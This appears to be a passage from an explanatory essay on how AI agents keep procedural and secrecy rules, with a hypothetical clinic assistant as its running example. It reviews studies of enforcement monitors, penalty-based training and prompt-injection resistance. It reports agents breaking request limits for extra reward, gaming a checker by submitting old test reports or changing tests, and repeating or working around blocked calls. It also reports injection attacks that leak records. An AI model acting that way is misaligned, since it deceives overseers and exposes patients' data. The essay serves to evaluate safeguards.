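Elkoussy and Perez think models often take shortcuts when following a procedure becomes laborious, for example by making several calls at once instead of one by one. Batching calls often doesn't matter for sums, but if the assistant at the clinic requests approval and opens the record in the same batch, it opens the record before the nurse can answer.

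They then compared two kinds of enforcement. The first blocks a forbidden call and warns the agent, which can carry on. The second also blocks the call, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each figure comes from 360 runs:

| Model | Compliance, no enforcement | Compliance, warning | Compliance, termination | Correct, no enforcement | Correct, warning | Correct, termination |
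|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
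| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, and termination gave the fewest correct answers for five. An agent that can continue after a refusal can correct its mistake. With warnings, five models gave fewer correct answers, although Elkoussy and Perez write that warnings helped most models on both measures. The average rose by about two percentage points only because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B improved so much.

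The warning version is also weaker than hard enforcement because it lets a blocked call through if the agent's next call repeats it exactly, treating the repeat as a deliberate override. Agents repeated the call after only about 1% of warnings about overall order. At the clinic, though, a single repeated `send_email` would release the record, so its monitor should refuse the second attempt too.

### Training a four-billion-parameter model

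Elkoussy and Perez next trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 300 simplified tasks of three to eight calls, with 16 attempts at each task. They then tested it on the full benchmark and on several smaller sets. One set used two patterns left out of training, and another kept familiar patterns but renamed the tools, so that `tool_a` might become `verify_checksum`.

| Test tasks | Number | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
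|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Patterns left out of training | 39 | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar patterns, new tool names | 39 | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

On the full benchmark, the trained model complied almost as well as the untrained Gemma 4 31B, which is about eight times its size. Its gains on new patterns and new names suggest that it learned something general about following a procedure. If that carried over to the clinic, the assistant might still follow its rules after someone renames `read_record`.

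Part of the gain on the full benchmark came from the model learning to stop. Before training, it averaged 50.5 calls per task, often cycling through the tools without making progress and breaking ordering rules. After training, it averaged 9.1. Making fewer calls doesn't explain the gains on the two smaller sets, where the number of calls hardly changed.

Training made some results worse. On one pattern with one loop inside another, correct answers fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, although the tests included only seven such tasks. Elkoussy and Perez say the untrained model had been passing these tasks with very short runs that never carried out the inner loop. The trained model attempted the whole procedure and got it wrong.

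A compliance score of 0.775 means that the average run broke rules carrying 22.5% of the weight, not that 77.5% of runs kept every rule. That would be far too much for a clinic if the secrecy rule were among those broken. Compliance was only half of the reward, so a model trained on correct answers alone might have shown some of the same improvement. The experiment tested one small model with arithmetic tools. No task involved a secret or an attacker, and Elkoussy and Perez say their rules don't cover privacy.

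### When breaking the rule earns more

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) studies situations like the referral example, in which the assistant earns more by breaking the rule. In one task, an agent completes computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. Its instructions limit how many requests it may send, but its tools let it send more, and the extra requests get more real work done. As with the clinic's secrecy rule, whether a call is allowed depends on the agent's earlier calls.

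Shen trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B, another small model, in two ways. One copy got a reward only for the work it did. The other got the same reward, minus 1 if it broke any requirement during the run. With this penalty, unlike with the weighted score, good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

The penalty has to be larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rules. In another of Shen's tasks, the best run that follows the rules scores 0.87, while a run that breaks them can score 0.91. A penalty of 1 lowers the second score to −0.09. But the penalty is the same for one violation as for ten, so once an agent has leaked one record, leaking another doesn't increase the penalty.

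The table gives results for the request task, with 48 attempts per model under each limit:

| Measure | Before training | Trained on the task only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished without breaking the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Work done under the strict limit (maximum 1) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done under a raised limit (maximum 1) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

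All three models reached the minimum goal in every attempt under the strict limit. After training on the task alone, a model that had usually kept the limit usually broke it, even though the limit stayed in its instructions throughout. In a longer training run, the model learned to break rules even though doing so helped in only a quarter of the tasks. By the end, it broke the request limit and benefited from doing so in 97.9% of test attempts. A company that rewards an assistant only for finished work could therefore be training it to ignore the clinic's rule.

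The penalty helped a lot. When Shen raised the limit, the model trained with the penalty used the extra requests in 93.8% of attempts and did more work than the original model, so the penalty hadn't simply made it overly cautious. The clinic needs the same kind of test for its own assistant.

Still, the model broke the strict limit in 4 of 48 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 20%. None of the four violations earned more than the best run within the rules, so the penalty may have stopped the model from cheating for gain but left some ordinary mistakes, though a leaked record harms the patient either way.

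The penalty worked less well on a model that had already learned to break the request limit. After further training with the penalty, it still broke the limit in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for the task-only version. Developers should therefore include the penalty from the start of training.

Some of Shen's other tests are closer to the clinic's precondition rule. The agent had to publish work with a valid test report and a valid approval, but the owner changed the requirements during the task, so an earlier approval could become invalid. None of the models had trained on these tasks. The model trained with the penalty published correctly in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 67.2% for the original model and 53.1% for the one trained on the task alone. When permission to use an outside vendor also changed during the task, the penalty-trained model's rate was only 56.3%.

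Success rates also varied with the setting. Shen rewrote the approval task for several kinds of business while keeping the underlying steps the same. The model trained with the penalty succeeded in 87.5% of attempts in a warehouse setting but only 45.8% in public services. A clinic therefore can't assume that a rate measured in another business applies to its own assistant.

A model may also learn to exploit its checker. In Shen's software-repair task, the reward depended on test reports, and the agent could submit an old report or change the tests. After training on this reward, the model broke the rules in all 48 attempts, up from 1 before training. Its reported score approached the maximum while it did less actual repair.

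If the clinic trains its assistant with a rule that mentions `read_record` but not `list_appointments`, training would not penalize the assistant for emailing patient data it got from the second tool, and it might learn to do so. Elkoussy and Perez recommend using the same rules for training and enforcement to keep the two consistent, but then any omission affects both. The clinic should therefore also run its fictional-patient test on the trained assistant.

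### Resistance to planted instructions in the largest models

Training has reduced prompt injection considerably in the leading companies' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In the company's own tests of instructions planted in outside material, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one eighteenth as often. GPT-6 Sol did less well, resisting 97.13% of attacks in October, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

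Gray Swan, a security company, runs a harder test that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts at each goal. Attackers succeeded at least once in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different attacks and safeguards, so comparing each company's new model with its older one is more informative than comparing the two companies.

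OpenAI also tested its models on office work in which the agent could easily do something the user hadn't authorised. This comes closer to the clinic's rule than the injection tests do, because OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to follow a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when it must get approval before sending a message or buying something. The table gives the rate of two kinds of failure, with and without the policy in the model's instructions:

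| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent data where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Sent an unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

Astra without the policy did better than the older model with it, so the newer training seems to have helped more than the instruction did. Giving Astra the policy made little difference to either failure. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so failure rates in ordinary work should be lower. But a clinic that adds a confirmation policy to a well-trained model shouldn't expect the policy to remove the remaining leaks.

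Astra, the newer model, is also less likely to try to get around a refusal. In one test, after a second model blocked an action with an instruction not to try anything similar, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating nearly the same command. Astra never did. When the environment returned a warning, such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. An assistant that accepts a refusal makes fewer useless calls and has fewer chances to find a tool that the clinic forgot to list.

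These rates depend heavily on how the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. Published rates can also reflect protections other than training. For Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, added safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%, VentureBeat reports.

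Training on more attacks can leave agents easier to hijack, according to research reported by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz also warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

The July 2026 test in which all 720 injection attempts on Claude models failed now looks less reassuring. Soon afterwards, the security researcher Johann Rehberger designed a targeted attack on Anthropic's coding agent that worked in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries (Heaton, 2026, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*).

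### Ten thousand sessions at the clinic

Suppose training gets the clinic's assistant to keep the secrecy rule in 99.5% of sessions. The unguarded models that Kamath and colleagues tested did much worse, breaking their policies in roughly one run in five. The table compares the two rates over 10,000 sessions. A complete monitor covers every way to read and send patient data, while the incomplete one misses a tenth of the violations.

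| Rule kept in | Sessions with a violation, no monitor | With a complete monitor | With an incomplete monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of sessions | 2,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 99.5% of sessions | 50 | 0 | 5 |

Training is still useful when the monitor catches every violation, because the monitor would interrupt 50 sessions instead of 2,000, and an interrupted agent may give up on a task it could have finished another way. If the monitor misses some violations, training also cuts the number that get through from 200 to 5, assuming the trained model's violations are no harder to catch. That assumption may be false if the model learned from a checker with the same gaps as the monitor.

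Training without a monitor may be acceptable even with 50 violations, if most are harmless emails that the plain secrecy rule happens to forbid. A well-trained model might also recognise patient data that arrives through an unlisted tool, and it could learn requirements that nobody can write as a formula. I think these are reasonable grounds for relying on training alone in a clinic whose assistant reads only the clinic's documents and writes only to its staff.

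It is much weaker when the assistant reads the open web, because an attacker can look for inputs on which it fails. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 sessions open a page containing an attack that works 70% of the time, about the middle of the range that Rehberger found. Those sessions produce 70 violations, and the other 9,900 produce about 50. The share of sessions in which the assistant keeps the rule falls only slightly, to 98.8%, but the attacker has obtained 70 records. A complete monitor would have refused all of those emails, however persuasive the page was.

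A clinic without a monitor would also have to check the 99.5% figure itself. To be 95% confident that the assistant breaks the rule in fewer than 0.5% of sessions, the clinic would need about 600 test sessions in a row without a violation, since 0.995 to the power of 600 is about 5%. The result would apply only to sessions like those it tested, and the clinic would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.
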